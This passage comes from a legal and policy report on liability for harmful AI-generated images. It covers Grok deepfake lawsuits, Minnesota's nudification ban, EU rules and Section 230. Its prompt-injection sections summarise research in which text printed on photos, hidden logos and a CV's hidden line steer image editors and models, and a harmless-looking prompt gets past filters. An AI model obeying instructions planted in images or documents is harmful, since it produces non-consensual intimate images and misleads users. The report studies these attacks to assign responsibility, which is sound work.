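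Developers can fairly object that companies may do the things on a list like this and nothing more. The English rule that a profession's common practice has to withstand scrutiny would help with that. Small developers may also struggle with the account reviews, which is a reason to expect less monitoring from them, but not to excuse them from refusing plain requests.

Developers' duty of care continues after release, so how they respond to reports also matters. Mindgard says it told OpenAI about its ChatGPT findings in May 2026 and received only an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the wording, but that the block was easy to get around. OpenAI did more after the BBC called. It would be hard to fairly blame the company for failing to predict that particular wording, but much easier to blame a company that takes weeks and a reporter's phone call to deal properly with a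 weakness it already knows about.

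## Images the user did not ask for

Users do not always choose what a generated picture shows, although the argument for blaming them assumes that they do. A photograph that a user uploads may contain an instruction written by a stranger. The company's language model may add details when it rewrites the request. The image generator may also respond to a harmless request by depicting violence or nudity that nobody mentioned.

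Users in these situations usually haven't defeated a safeguard, and may not learn that anything is wrong until the picture appears, so most of the reasons for blaming a jailbreaker don't apply to them. The terms of service that Pandit and colleagues studied make little allowance for this. Users can still be to blame for what they do next, such as choosing to post an indecent picture of a colleague that they got by accident.

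### Instructions in pictures and web pages

Prompt injection was a problem for language models before it reached image generators. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026), a November paper on documents, states the rule that a system ought to follow: outside material may supply evidence for an answer, but it has no authority to give orders. Let S be the company's policy, Q the user's request, D the document and A an instruction that an attacker has inserted into it. The model M then produces the response

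y = M(S, Q, D ⊕ A)

where ⊕ means that A now sits inside D. Under the rule, only S and Q may tell the model what to do.

The rule is hard to enforce because the model receives all of this together, as with the bakery's website. A well-written database program keeps commands apart from data, so nothing a customer types into the name field can run as a command. For a language model, even a label that marks part of the material as untrusted is just more tokens. Developers can train a model to respect the label, which makes it obey inserted instructions less often, but nothing in the design prevents it from obeying them. The paper also tests the same documents as pictures of pages, M(S, Q, R(D ⊕ A)), where R turns the text into an image. The trust rule stays the same, but a filter that searches only text can't read the documents.

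*DE-FIVE* (2026) gives the example of a CV with a hidden line recommending the applicant for interview. An employer who asks an AI system for a fair assessment may instead get the recommendation the applicant wrote. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers embedded text in ordinary photographs and found wordings that consistently made GPT-4-turbo output text they had chosen instead of a description of the picture.

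An image tool can meet such instructions in two places. One is the chat model, which may read a web page before it writes the request for the generator, as in the bakery poster example. *VPI-Bench* (2025) measured this weakness in assistants that operate a computer or a browser. In tests built on Amazon, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried to carry out the planted instruction 47.78% of the time and succeeded 31.67% of the time, compared with 5.56% and 4.44% for the older Sonnet 3.5. Assistants that worked through a browser typically tried every time. With email and messaging, the rates for the two Sonnet models often exceeded 40%, perhaps because an assistant that handles messages is supposed to act on some of what others write. These models are now old and the study covered assistants in general, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a planted instruction would affect a poster today.

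Instructions from a stranger can also be in the uploaded picture itself. Recent editing systems let users circle a lamp, draw an arrow and write a note about where it should go. The system should obey that note if the user wrote it and ignore it if a stranger did, but the pixels are the same in both cases. Ignoring all writing in pictures would remove a useful feature, while obeying all of it would let anyone who made a picture control what the system does for whoever uploads it. Better image recognition can't solve this, because the picture contains no record of who wrote on it.

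### How often image editors follow such instructions

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* tested image editing systems on 1,054 pictures with harmful instructions drawn or written on them and no typed request. The attacks got past the safeguards of four commercial systems 85.7% of the time on average, with a high of 97.5% on the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit. On GPT-Image-1.5, 52% of attempts produced a valid edit that another AI model, acting as judge, rated as seriously harmful. The researchers also tried having the model assess whether an edit would be safe before making it. On a downloaded copy of Qwen-Image-Edit with no other safeguard, this defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 66.9%.

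The user was the attacker in these tests, so the rates describe jailbreaks. An innocent user would normally type a request too, and the system might follow that instead of the attacker's instructions.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested what happens when words printed on an image conflict with the user's request. They printed short instructions on photographs of faces, then asked for something harmless, such as the look of an old film photograph. The printed words called for nudity, blood, a change of ethnicity, or a hat or glasses. Both downloadable systems and commercial ones from OpenAI and ByteDance shifted their pictures toward the printed words, and larger print generally had more effect. This is the most worrying kind of case for the view that users are responsible, since a person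 who wanted a nostalgic portrait could end up with a non-consensual intimate image. The researchers scored how closely each picture matched the printed word, but did not report how many pictures would have broken a company's rules. The systems they tested date from early 2025 or before.

Users have a chance to notice large print, but a picture can also influence an editing system without any visible sign. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo (2026) hid logos in pictures by changing colour values very slightly, by two steps on a scale of 0 to 255 in one experiment. When someone later asked an editing system to add an object, it sometimes drew the object with the logo on it. A user who asked for a handbag might get one from a brand they had never mentioned.

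The researchers studied two ways of getting such pictures to users. An attacker could run a free image service and add the logo to every picture it returned. When users then edited those pictures with Gemini or GPT, the logo appeared 44.4% of the time on average. An attacker could also publish a tampered open-weight model whose pictures already contained the logo, which worked 32.2% of the time. Success depended heavily on the request. With a Mercedes-Benz logo hidden in the picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew it in 45% of edits that added a car but in only 4% of those that added a bag. The logo also survived much better on a plain background than on a busy one. Redrawing the background before the edit stopped 87.4% of the attacks through the free service and 92.3% of those through the tampered model.

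A hidden logo influences the editor without giving it an instruction, so it is a borderline case of prompt injection, and a bag with the wrong brand isn't a prohibited picture. Sun and colleagues say that harmful content could be delivered the same way, but they tested only logos. Harmful content would also have to get past an image checker, which wouldn't normally block a handbag. The study does show how hard it would be for the user to work out what happened. The original picture looks normal, so when the unwanted object appears, the user can't tell whether the first service or the editor put it there.

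### Who is responsible for an injected picture

In a prompt injection, the stranger who planted the instruction makes the decisive choice and bears most of the blame. Whether the user could have known depends on the method. A user who uploads a photograph with a sentence printed across it might reasonably notice the sentence, but nobody can be expected to spot a colour change of two steps or search the code of a bakery's website for hidden text.

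The developer chose to let its tool act on material from strangers, even though it did not choose the content. People have known about prompt injection in language models since 2022, so a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. It may still have a good excuse, because no one has a complete solution. The excuse is weaker for pictures than for text, since a developer can compare the result with what the user typed. If a user asks only for an old-film look and the tool produces a nude picture, the service can withhold it without establishing who wrote the instruction. It could also ask the user before following any writing it finds in an upload, though people who wrote the notes themselves would have to make an extra click.

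A jailbreaker could claim to be the victim of an injection and say that the marked picture came from the internet. The company's records would often help to test that claim. If the user typed the same request and received three refusals before uploading the picture, the claim is hard to believe. It is much more plausible if there were no refusals and the typed request had nothing to do with the result. A company should check these records before it closes an account.

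### Details that the company's model adds

When a company's system rewrites a prompt, it can add things the user did not ask for. Usually the additions are harmless, like the scarf that OpenAI's chat model put on the otter. Rewriting can also make pictures safer. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares its instant mode with thinking mode, in which a reasoning model develops a basic request into a finished picture. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. When OpenAI tested both modes with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, instant mode generated one 22.0% of the time and thinking mode 6.7% of the time, before the safeguards removed any.

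The safeguards missed 12.5% of thinking mode's prohibited pictures, compared with 3.9% of instant mode's. The prompt filter alone would have caught 47.8% of thinking mode's and 77.2% of instant mode's. One possible reason is that the obvious cases had already gone, leaving the ones that filters find difficult. Overall, both modes would have shown users a prohibited picture in a little under 1% of attempts. The comparison matters for responsibility because it shows that a developer can influence which way its model changes a request. Jess Asato alleges that Grok's changes made things worse.

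### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

Asato is the Labour MP for Lowestoft, England. On 6 January 2026, while X users were asking Grok to undress women and children, she posted that doing this without consent was sexual assault. On about 11 January, users began asking Grok for similar images of her. Grok's output included pictures of her in a bikini and a video, made from one of her television interviews, that depicted a sexual assault. She said publicly on 12 January that she had not consented.

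The Labour MP Jess Asato filed a claim at the High Court in London on 3 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* describes it as the first claim under English law against the generation of deepfakes. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* mentions signs that similar claims will follow.

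The claim has two legal grounds, misuse of private information and data protection. Misuse of private information is a civil wrong that requires the claimant to have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. On data protection, according to JURIST, Asato relies on the parts of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation that cover fair and lawful use of personal data, sensitive data, the right to object, and the duty to build protection into a system's design. She says xAI is the "controller", the party that decides why and how personal data is used, both for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published.

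Her account of the video matters most for prompt rewriting, because her filing says the video included elements that no user had requested, such as the lifting of her clothing. She also points to Grok's system prompt. NDTV's *UK Lawmaker Seeks Order To Stop Grok From Generating Sexualised Images* quotes an instruction not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes, but also one stating that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". A further instruction lifted restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. That might be defensible for invented characters, but none of the quoted instructions covers stories about real people.

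Asato wants damages, compensation under data protection law, and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. In July she also asked for an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making images of her or training on her data. Her lawyer, Ravi Naik, calls the outcome "a choice, not a glitch". More than 100 campaigners and organisations have backed her.

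### xAI's defence

xAI filed its defence on 29 October and denies liability. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), which carried Reuters' report, the company says it did not breach data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It says that reasonable people would recognise the images it left online as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also says that she isn't entitled to the order she wants.

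Asato replied that the company "wants to have it both ways". She said xAI admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", drew on images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls, yet claims to be a neutral bystander. The quoted parts of the defence do not include such an admission.

If the rewriting happened as she says, the argument about prompts covers less than it seems to, because xAI's system partly wrote the text that reached the image generator. The company presumably has records of both the users' prompts and the rewritten versions, so a court could compare them to identify details the user did not specify. Those that appear only in the rewritten text came from the rewriting model, and those that appear in neither version came from the generator.

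xAI could reply that no employee chose these details, and that a person who requests a sexualised video of a real woman invites something of the kind. That is a fair reason to blame the user for more than the literal request. It is less helpful on data protection, because a company can decide how a system uses personal data without anyone there thinking about a particular person.

The argument that the images were plainly fictitious is stronger on privacy than on data protection. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, which would make little sense if false information about someone could never be personal data. On privacy, the English Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a dispute over a book about the singer Loreena McKennitt, that information can be private whether or not it is true. But readers of that book might have believed what it said, and xAI argues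 that nobody would believe these pictures. The High Court may have to decide whether exposing someone's body in an obvious fake intrudes on their privacy. Many people would say it does, since the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. But a rule covering every unflattering fake of a politician would also catch satire.

The users who asked for sexualised images of Asato knowingly chose the victim and the purpose. If her account is right, xAI's system added some of the worst details. Rewriting can also affect users with no bad intentions. Someone might ask for a picture of a friend at a swimming race and get a suggestive one because the model added a word or two. The user can't foresee that addition if the service doesn't show it. A developer could show the rewritten request and let the user edit it before the system generates an image. A user who read it and went ahead would then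 share responsibility for the result.

### Violence and nudity from a harmless-looking request

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard had got violent and sexual pictures from ChatGPT with an instruction that mentioned neither violence nor sex. The researchers had made a small change to a widely shared joke prompt, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The pictures showed injured and restrained people, and some included nudity. All of the people were AI-generated adults. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the instruction "perfectly innocent-looking".

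IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT titled one of the pictures "Grim crime scene aftermath". If the chat model wrote the title before the picture was made, it probably added the violence when it turned the user's instruction into a request for the generator. If the title came afterwards, one part of OpenAI's system identified a crime scene in a picture that the image checker let through. Either way, the failure was inside the company's system, although violence alone doesn't always break OpenAI's rules, which allow some extreme gore for purposes such as news and history.

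OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC's enquiry, but Mindgard says that small changes to the wording still got past them. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from findings like this, but the BBC reviewed examples of the pictures. The claim is also plausible because the wording contains nothing forbidden for a prompt filter to detect, so blocking one version doesn't block the others.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and was not involved in the research, called the companies' task "mountainous" because models don't understand intent or context. That is a reasonable defence of a prompt filter that passed an innocent sentence, but it is a weaker excuse for an image checker, which doesn't need to understand intent to recognise a bound and injured woman.

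The researchers were not innocent users in this sense, because they altered the prompt to look for failures. Anyone who learns from them what the altered prompt does and sends it to get such pictures is jailbreaking, but someone who copies the same prompt from a friend as a joke is not. In the second case, no person chose the violent content. The system filled in what the request left open, using what it had learned from training pictures that the developer selected. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale made a similar point in an account published on 22 June, writing that the women in the pictures aren't real but resemble people in the training images.

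Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (14 July 2026) reported Mindgard's finding that the technique also worked on Grok, which produced nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. If so, an ordinary user is less likely to get such a picture by accident, and a user who keeps trying after several refusals starts to look like someone attempting a jailbreak.

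Grok's terms warn users that the service may respond with sexual situations or violence if they choose certain features or use suggestive or coarse language. A user who had read that warning would still have had no reason to expect such pictures from a prompt that contained no such language. xAI had more opportunity to find out that this could happen, because Nightingale's description of the technique had been online for three weeks when Axios published its report, and the company could have tried it on Grok in an afternoon.

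## What laws and courts have decided so far

By early December 2026, no reported American ruling had decided whether xAI owes anything to the people in Grok's pictures. Judges had ruled on whether plaintiffs could stay anonymous, where some of the lawsuits would take place, and whether Minnesota could enforce a new law while xAI challenged it. Lawmakers have gone further, with some rules for the person who makes or shares a picture, some for the platform that shows it, and some for the company that supplies the tool. A jailbreak rarely helps the legal defense of the user who carried it out, so the dispute is mostly about whether it helps the company's.

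### People who make or share the pictures

The main federal law in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image online, including an AI-made picture that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for a picture of an adult and three for one of a minor. When the picture shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm.

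The Act leaves large gaps. It punishes publishing, so a man who makes a sexual picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself doesn't break it. Other laws do make it a crime to possess sexual abuse material showing children. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, which excludes most of the bikini pictures that Grok made in the winter of 2025–26. When Grok's account posted a picture in reply to a user, it is unclear who published it. A prosecutor would probably charge the user, who knew what the picture would show. It would be much harder to prove that anyone at the company knowingly published that picture.

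In England and Wales, sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes, has been an offence since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody does. In the colleague's case, the man therefore commits a crime when the image generator produces the picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing such pictures.

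Canadian MPs amended a criminal-law bill in April 2026 to cover AI-generated images and "nearly nude" ones. They rejected broader wording that would have covered other sexualised or humiliating images, such as a person in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises.

Jailbreaking an image generator is not a defence to any of these offences, and it usually helps the prosecution because it is evidence of intent.

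The Take It Down Act doesn't let victims sue. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let them bring federal claims over sexually explicit AI-made images. By late January 2026, it had passed the Senate unanimously but still needed House approval (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

### Platforms that show the pictures

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The duty begins with the victim's report, so it applies whether the person who made the picture used a jailbreak, a plain request or Photoshop.

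The removal duty helps victims less than it may seem to. The woman who brought the first proposed class action over Grok says she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January, and that Grok had put her in a bikini by the next day. Hendrix reported that the picture stayed up for three days, that more than a hundred people saw it, and that X refused to take it down. The duty had not yet begun, and it probably would not have covered a bikini picture anyway. Victims also have to find a picture before they can report it, and many never do.

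The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content, and Britain's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties. These laws cover a platform's design as well as individual pictures, so a regulator can ask why X put photo editing next to everyone's photographs without first checking how people would use it.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

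Minnesota chose to regulate the supplier. In February 2026, three women told a state House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made fake sexual pictures of them and dozens of other women. The House passed the bill in April with one vote against, the Senate passed it with none, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such a service. To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person shown. Minnesota's criminal code counts the buttocks, breast and inner thigh as intimate parts, so the ban can apply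 to some swimwear pictures that the Take It Down Act doesn't cover.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. If a court valued the colleague's loss at $200,000, as in the earlier example, she could ask the company for $600,000. The text does not require her to prove that the company was careless or knew about the picture.

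The law doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a user defeats a developer's safeguards, the developer could argue that it did everything reasonable to prevent the misuse and so didn't "allow" it. This argument is plausible against the ban on letting users nudify pictures, but weak against the ban on nudifying a picture "on behalf of a user", which is a fair description of what an online image generator does.

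The other argument relies on an exemption for tools that require the user's technical skill, defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. The exemption protects programs like Photoshop. A developer could argue that its service also qualifies if only an expert jailbreaker can get a nude picture from it. But the jailbreaker uses that skill to get past the filter, and the generator still draws the body. The argument would also fail once someone posted the jailbreak prompt online, because copying it takes no skill.

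### xAI's free-speech challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to TechSpot, the company warned that the law could cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless swimwear, and calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion.

The outcome may depend on whether the law regulates pictures or tools. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of what a picture shows, and such a law survives only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A law that regulates what a tool can do gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

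In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues for the easier test. Its best evidence is the law's exemption for skilled work, which lets a person make the same picture in Photoshop. But whether a tool breaks the law still depends on what its pictures show. The exemption also complicates the state's account of the harm, because the woman in the picture suffers much the same humiliation whichever program made it. In reply, the state points to scale, since Grok needs no skill and takes seconds, and xAI itself counted more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. A legislature can reasonably start with the method that does the most damage.

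According to the state, xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of real people without consent. The two sides mainly disagree about the lawful pictures that the ban would also stop.

One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota answers that the realism requirement exempts parody, and that a satirist could use Photoshop instead. The first argument works for an absurd picture but not for a believable one, since viewers may well think it shows the politician's real chest. By making the second argument, Minnesota concedes that the ban may cover the picture.

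xAI's better example is consent, for which the law has no exception. A woman who asks an image generator to make a nude picture of her from her own photograph harms nobody, yet the service would break the law by complying. Minnesota replies that she can take a nude photograph instead. That shows the burden on her is small, but the ban still stops some harmless pictures, and the court would have to decide whether there are enough of them to matter. xAI is asking for a ruling against the whole law, so it has to show that the unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The state says that xAI has given figures for illegal uses of Grok but nothing comparable for the lawful pictures it wants to protect.

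xAI also objects that the law punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce the ban. Minnesota responds that xAI can evidently identify illegal uses of Grok and has still failed to stop them. This is a good answer to xAI but a poor one to a developer with much better safeguards, which could face the same penalty for the same picture. Twenty successful jailbreaks could cost a developer up to $10 million, however careful it had been. The $500,000 is a maximum, though, and a court could set a lower figure for a careful company.

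xAI also says that existing laws, including the Take It Down Act and an earlier Minnesota law on deepfakes, deal with the problem. Minnesota points out that these laws mostly help after a picture has spread, whereas it considers the person depicted wronged as soon as the system makes the picture. It adds that more than half of victims don't know who made the images, which makes it hard to sue or prosecute anyone except the supplier.

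### The rulings on Minnesota's law

On 31 July, the day before the law took effect, Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block it. He noted in his *Order* (2026) that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect. The delay suggested to him that any harm to the company was not immediate.

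In August, the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*, the department argued that only users should bear the blame, which is close to xAI's position in its own lawsuits.

On 4 September, the judge refused a longer-lasting order, called a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, and that the balance of harms between the two sides and the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

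xAI then won on appeal, at least for the time being. On 2 October the 8th Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while it considers the case. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The law had been in force for two months. By early December there was no report of a further ruling.

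The constitutional question remains undecided. The appeals judges may have issued the order because they expect xAI to win, since likelihood of success is one of the factors courts consider. They may equally have wanted to avoid large penalties under a law whose validity was in doubt.

xAI told the judge that it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines under the state's law, MPR News (2026) reported. On appeal it said that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. Both statements can be true, because at $500,000 a picture even a rare failure is expensive. Whatever the courts decide, the first statement shows that xAI can switch off the risky features when the fines are high enough.

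### European rules for developers

From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a general image generator, the important question is how the law should treat a developer that has tried to prevent such pictures. In the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective measures against them. Under that approach, a developer wouldn't break the law every time a jailbreak succeeded, but weak safeguards wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Regulators would have to decide how effective the measures must be, and every commercial service that White Circle attacked with RISE failed some of the time.

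The other change is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a developer may have to pay for damage from a defective image generator even if nobody proves the developer was careless. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so blaming a jailbreaker would not reduce what the developer owes.

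The victim must first show that the image generator was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how others will foreseeably use it. A service that edits a photo to undress a stranger in response to a plain request would probably be defective, while one that does so only after a week of disguised requests might not be. A developer can therefore use the jailbreak as evidence that its product wasn't defective, but not as an excuse once a court has found that it was.

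The directive may still do little for the colleague. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not a violation of privacy alone. If she is humiliated but has no diagnosis, she will need another law. The directive also exempts free open-source software that its makers supply outside any business, including some open-weight models. A company that substantially changes someone else's product and puts it back on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability, so a business that fine-tunes a model to undress people couldn't pass the claim back to the original developer.

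Britain is no longer bound by EU law. Its government said in January 2026 that it would ban nudification apps, adding to the offences that already apply to users.

### Section 230 and pictures that a company's own system makes

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, may give American developers a defence that does not depend on their skill or care. It protects online services from liability for content that others provide. If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the person it defames can sue the user but generally not X. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the official summary of Minnesota's law, says the protection covers search engines and social media platforms for content that third parties post. The Minnesota law does not change Section 230, so if the protection also covers generated pictures, much of the law could be unenforceable against online services.

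X had already relied partly on Section 230 in April 2025, when it challenged a different Minnesota law, on election deepfakes, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*. The argument fits that case, where X hosted pictures and videos that other people had made, much better than it fits one where xAI's system makes the picture and Grok's account posts it.

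The dispute depends on how Section 230 defines a content provider. The definition includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so a service loses protection for content it helped to create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website was not protected when it required users to state preferences about their flatmates' sex and sexual orientation, because it had helped to develop the allegedly illegal content. The court also said that a site keeps its protection if it only offers neutral tools that people use illegally.

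xAI could say that Grok is such a tool, because the user supplies the photograph and the idea. The victim would answer that the user didn't supply the naked body. It came from the image generator, and it is the part of the picture that does the harm. This seems the better argument, and it would be stronger still if the system had added details that nobody requested, as Jess Asato alleges in London. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on another case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that content an AI system generates might fall outside the protection, but a remark at a hearing isn't a ruling.

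A jailbreak does not change this argument much. The user contributes more, because he chose the wording carefully, and the company is less to blame. But the image generator still drew the body, so the company remains partly responsible for creating the picture, which is all the definition requires.

In xAI's free-speech case against Minnesota, both sides struggle to be consistent. xAI's complaint refers to "images and videos that users create". That description would help xAI under Section 230, but the state uses it to argue that the company has no speech of its own to protect. Minnesota says that Grok only helps users generate content, which helps the state against xAI's free-speech argument but hurts victims who want to sue xAI as a creator. Both sides could avoid this problem by accepting that the user and the company make the picture together.

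Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions and has no force in European courts. It is also a poor defence against claims about a company's own promises. That is one advantage of suing over misleading assurances, as Virginia and Oregon have done.

### Private suits in the United States

The New Republic counted 16 plaintiffs, including the City of Baltimore, who had sued Musk's company before those two states did. The South Carolina woman in the bikini picture filed the first proposed class action in a California federal court on 23 January. Her suit makes eleven claims, including negligence, product liability, defamation and violation of privacy. It alleges that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards and didn't properly test Grok by trying to make it fail.

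On 16 March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them without their knowledge. They want damages and an order stopping Grok from producing such images. According to Minnesota's brief, an amended complaint of 7 July, apparently in the same case, was filed on behalf of five children. Two Arkansas families filed federal suits on 23 and 29 July over pictures of daughters under 15. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the brief. This isn't an admission of fault, because companies also set aside money for cases they expect to settle.

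The rulings in these cases so far are procedural:

- On 30 July a California federal judge allowed a group of women suing over Grok's pictures to stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.
- On 28 September a judge in the same state declined to pause a proposed class action by women or move it to Texas, as Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, reported.
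- On 20 October a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair, which accuses her of breaking its terms by suing in New York, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*.

The women won the first two rulings and xAI won the third. None of the rulings shows how a judge would assess Grok's safeguards. The two rulings about location affect how expensive the cases are, and a plaintiff who has to litigate in a distant court may accept a smaller settlement. The Texas ruling only allows xAI's claim against St. Clair to continue.

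A negligence claim that reaches trial will probably raise the question of superseding cause. The company's logs would help answer it, so plaintiffs have good reason to want to reach discovery, when courts can order companies to hand over their records.

### Regulators and a Dutch court

In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The commissioner can't impose a fine for this and would have to go to the Federal Court for a binding order, so the finding matters mainly as a judgment of the company's conduct.

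Other authorities have opened investigations:

- Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, announced one into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act.
- The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover.
- Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed in February. It is examining whether X used people's data lawfully, built protection into its design and assessed the risks in advance.
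- Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating X and xAI under data protection law.

Blaming a jailbreak is a weak answer to the Irish questions, because they concern what X did before anyone typed a request. If X never assessed the risk of letting strangers edit people's photographs, it doesn't matter how cleverly a user got around the safeguards.

Criminal investigators have looked at both users and X. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok-generated images by 3 March, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider inquiry, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend.

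The quickest results came from governments that blocked Grok. Indonesia cut off access on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January and restored it five days later, after xAI agreed to remove certain tools. Blocking puts pressure on a company, but it also cuts off people who were using the service lawfully, and a government could use the same power against a chatbot that criticised it.

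The closest a court has come to ruling on jailbreaks is a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing undressed pictures of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. xAI argued that it could not rule out every misuse by malicious users, but Offlimits showed that Grok could still make such pictures shortly before the hearing. The order came in fast-track proceedings, so it is not a final judgment, and courts in other countries are free to disagree. It does show that a judge can accept that perfect prevention is impossible and still order a company to do more to prevent misuse.

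### The rules compared

| Rule | Party bound | Is a user's jailbreak a defence? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, ban on publishing | Anyone who knowingly publishes the picture | No | In force since 19 May 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, duty to remove | Platforms that host users' content | No, because the duty begins with the victim's report | In force since 19 May 2026 |
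| Offences of creating or requesting an intimate image, England and Wales | The person who makes or requests it | No | In force since February 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | The company that supplies the tool | Not expressly, though a company could argue that it didn't "allow" the picture | On hold since 2 October 2026 during xAI's appeal |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Developers and users of AI systems | Not for the user; for a developer, it may depend on how good its safeguards were | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
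| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | No, if the product was defective | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Data protection law in the EU and UK | The company that decides how a system uses personal data | Probably not, if it failed to build in protection | Investigations open; xAI denies Asato's claim |
| American negligence law | Developers and users | Possibly for the developer, as a superseding cause | No reported ruling on xAI's liability |
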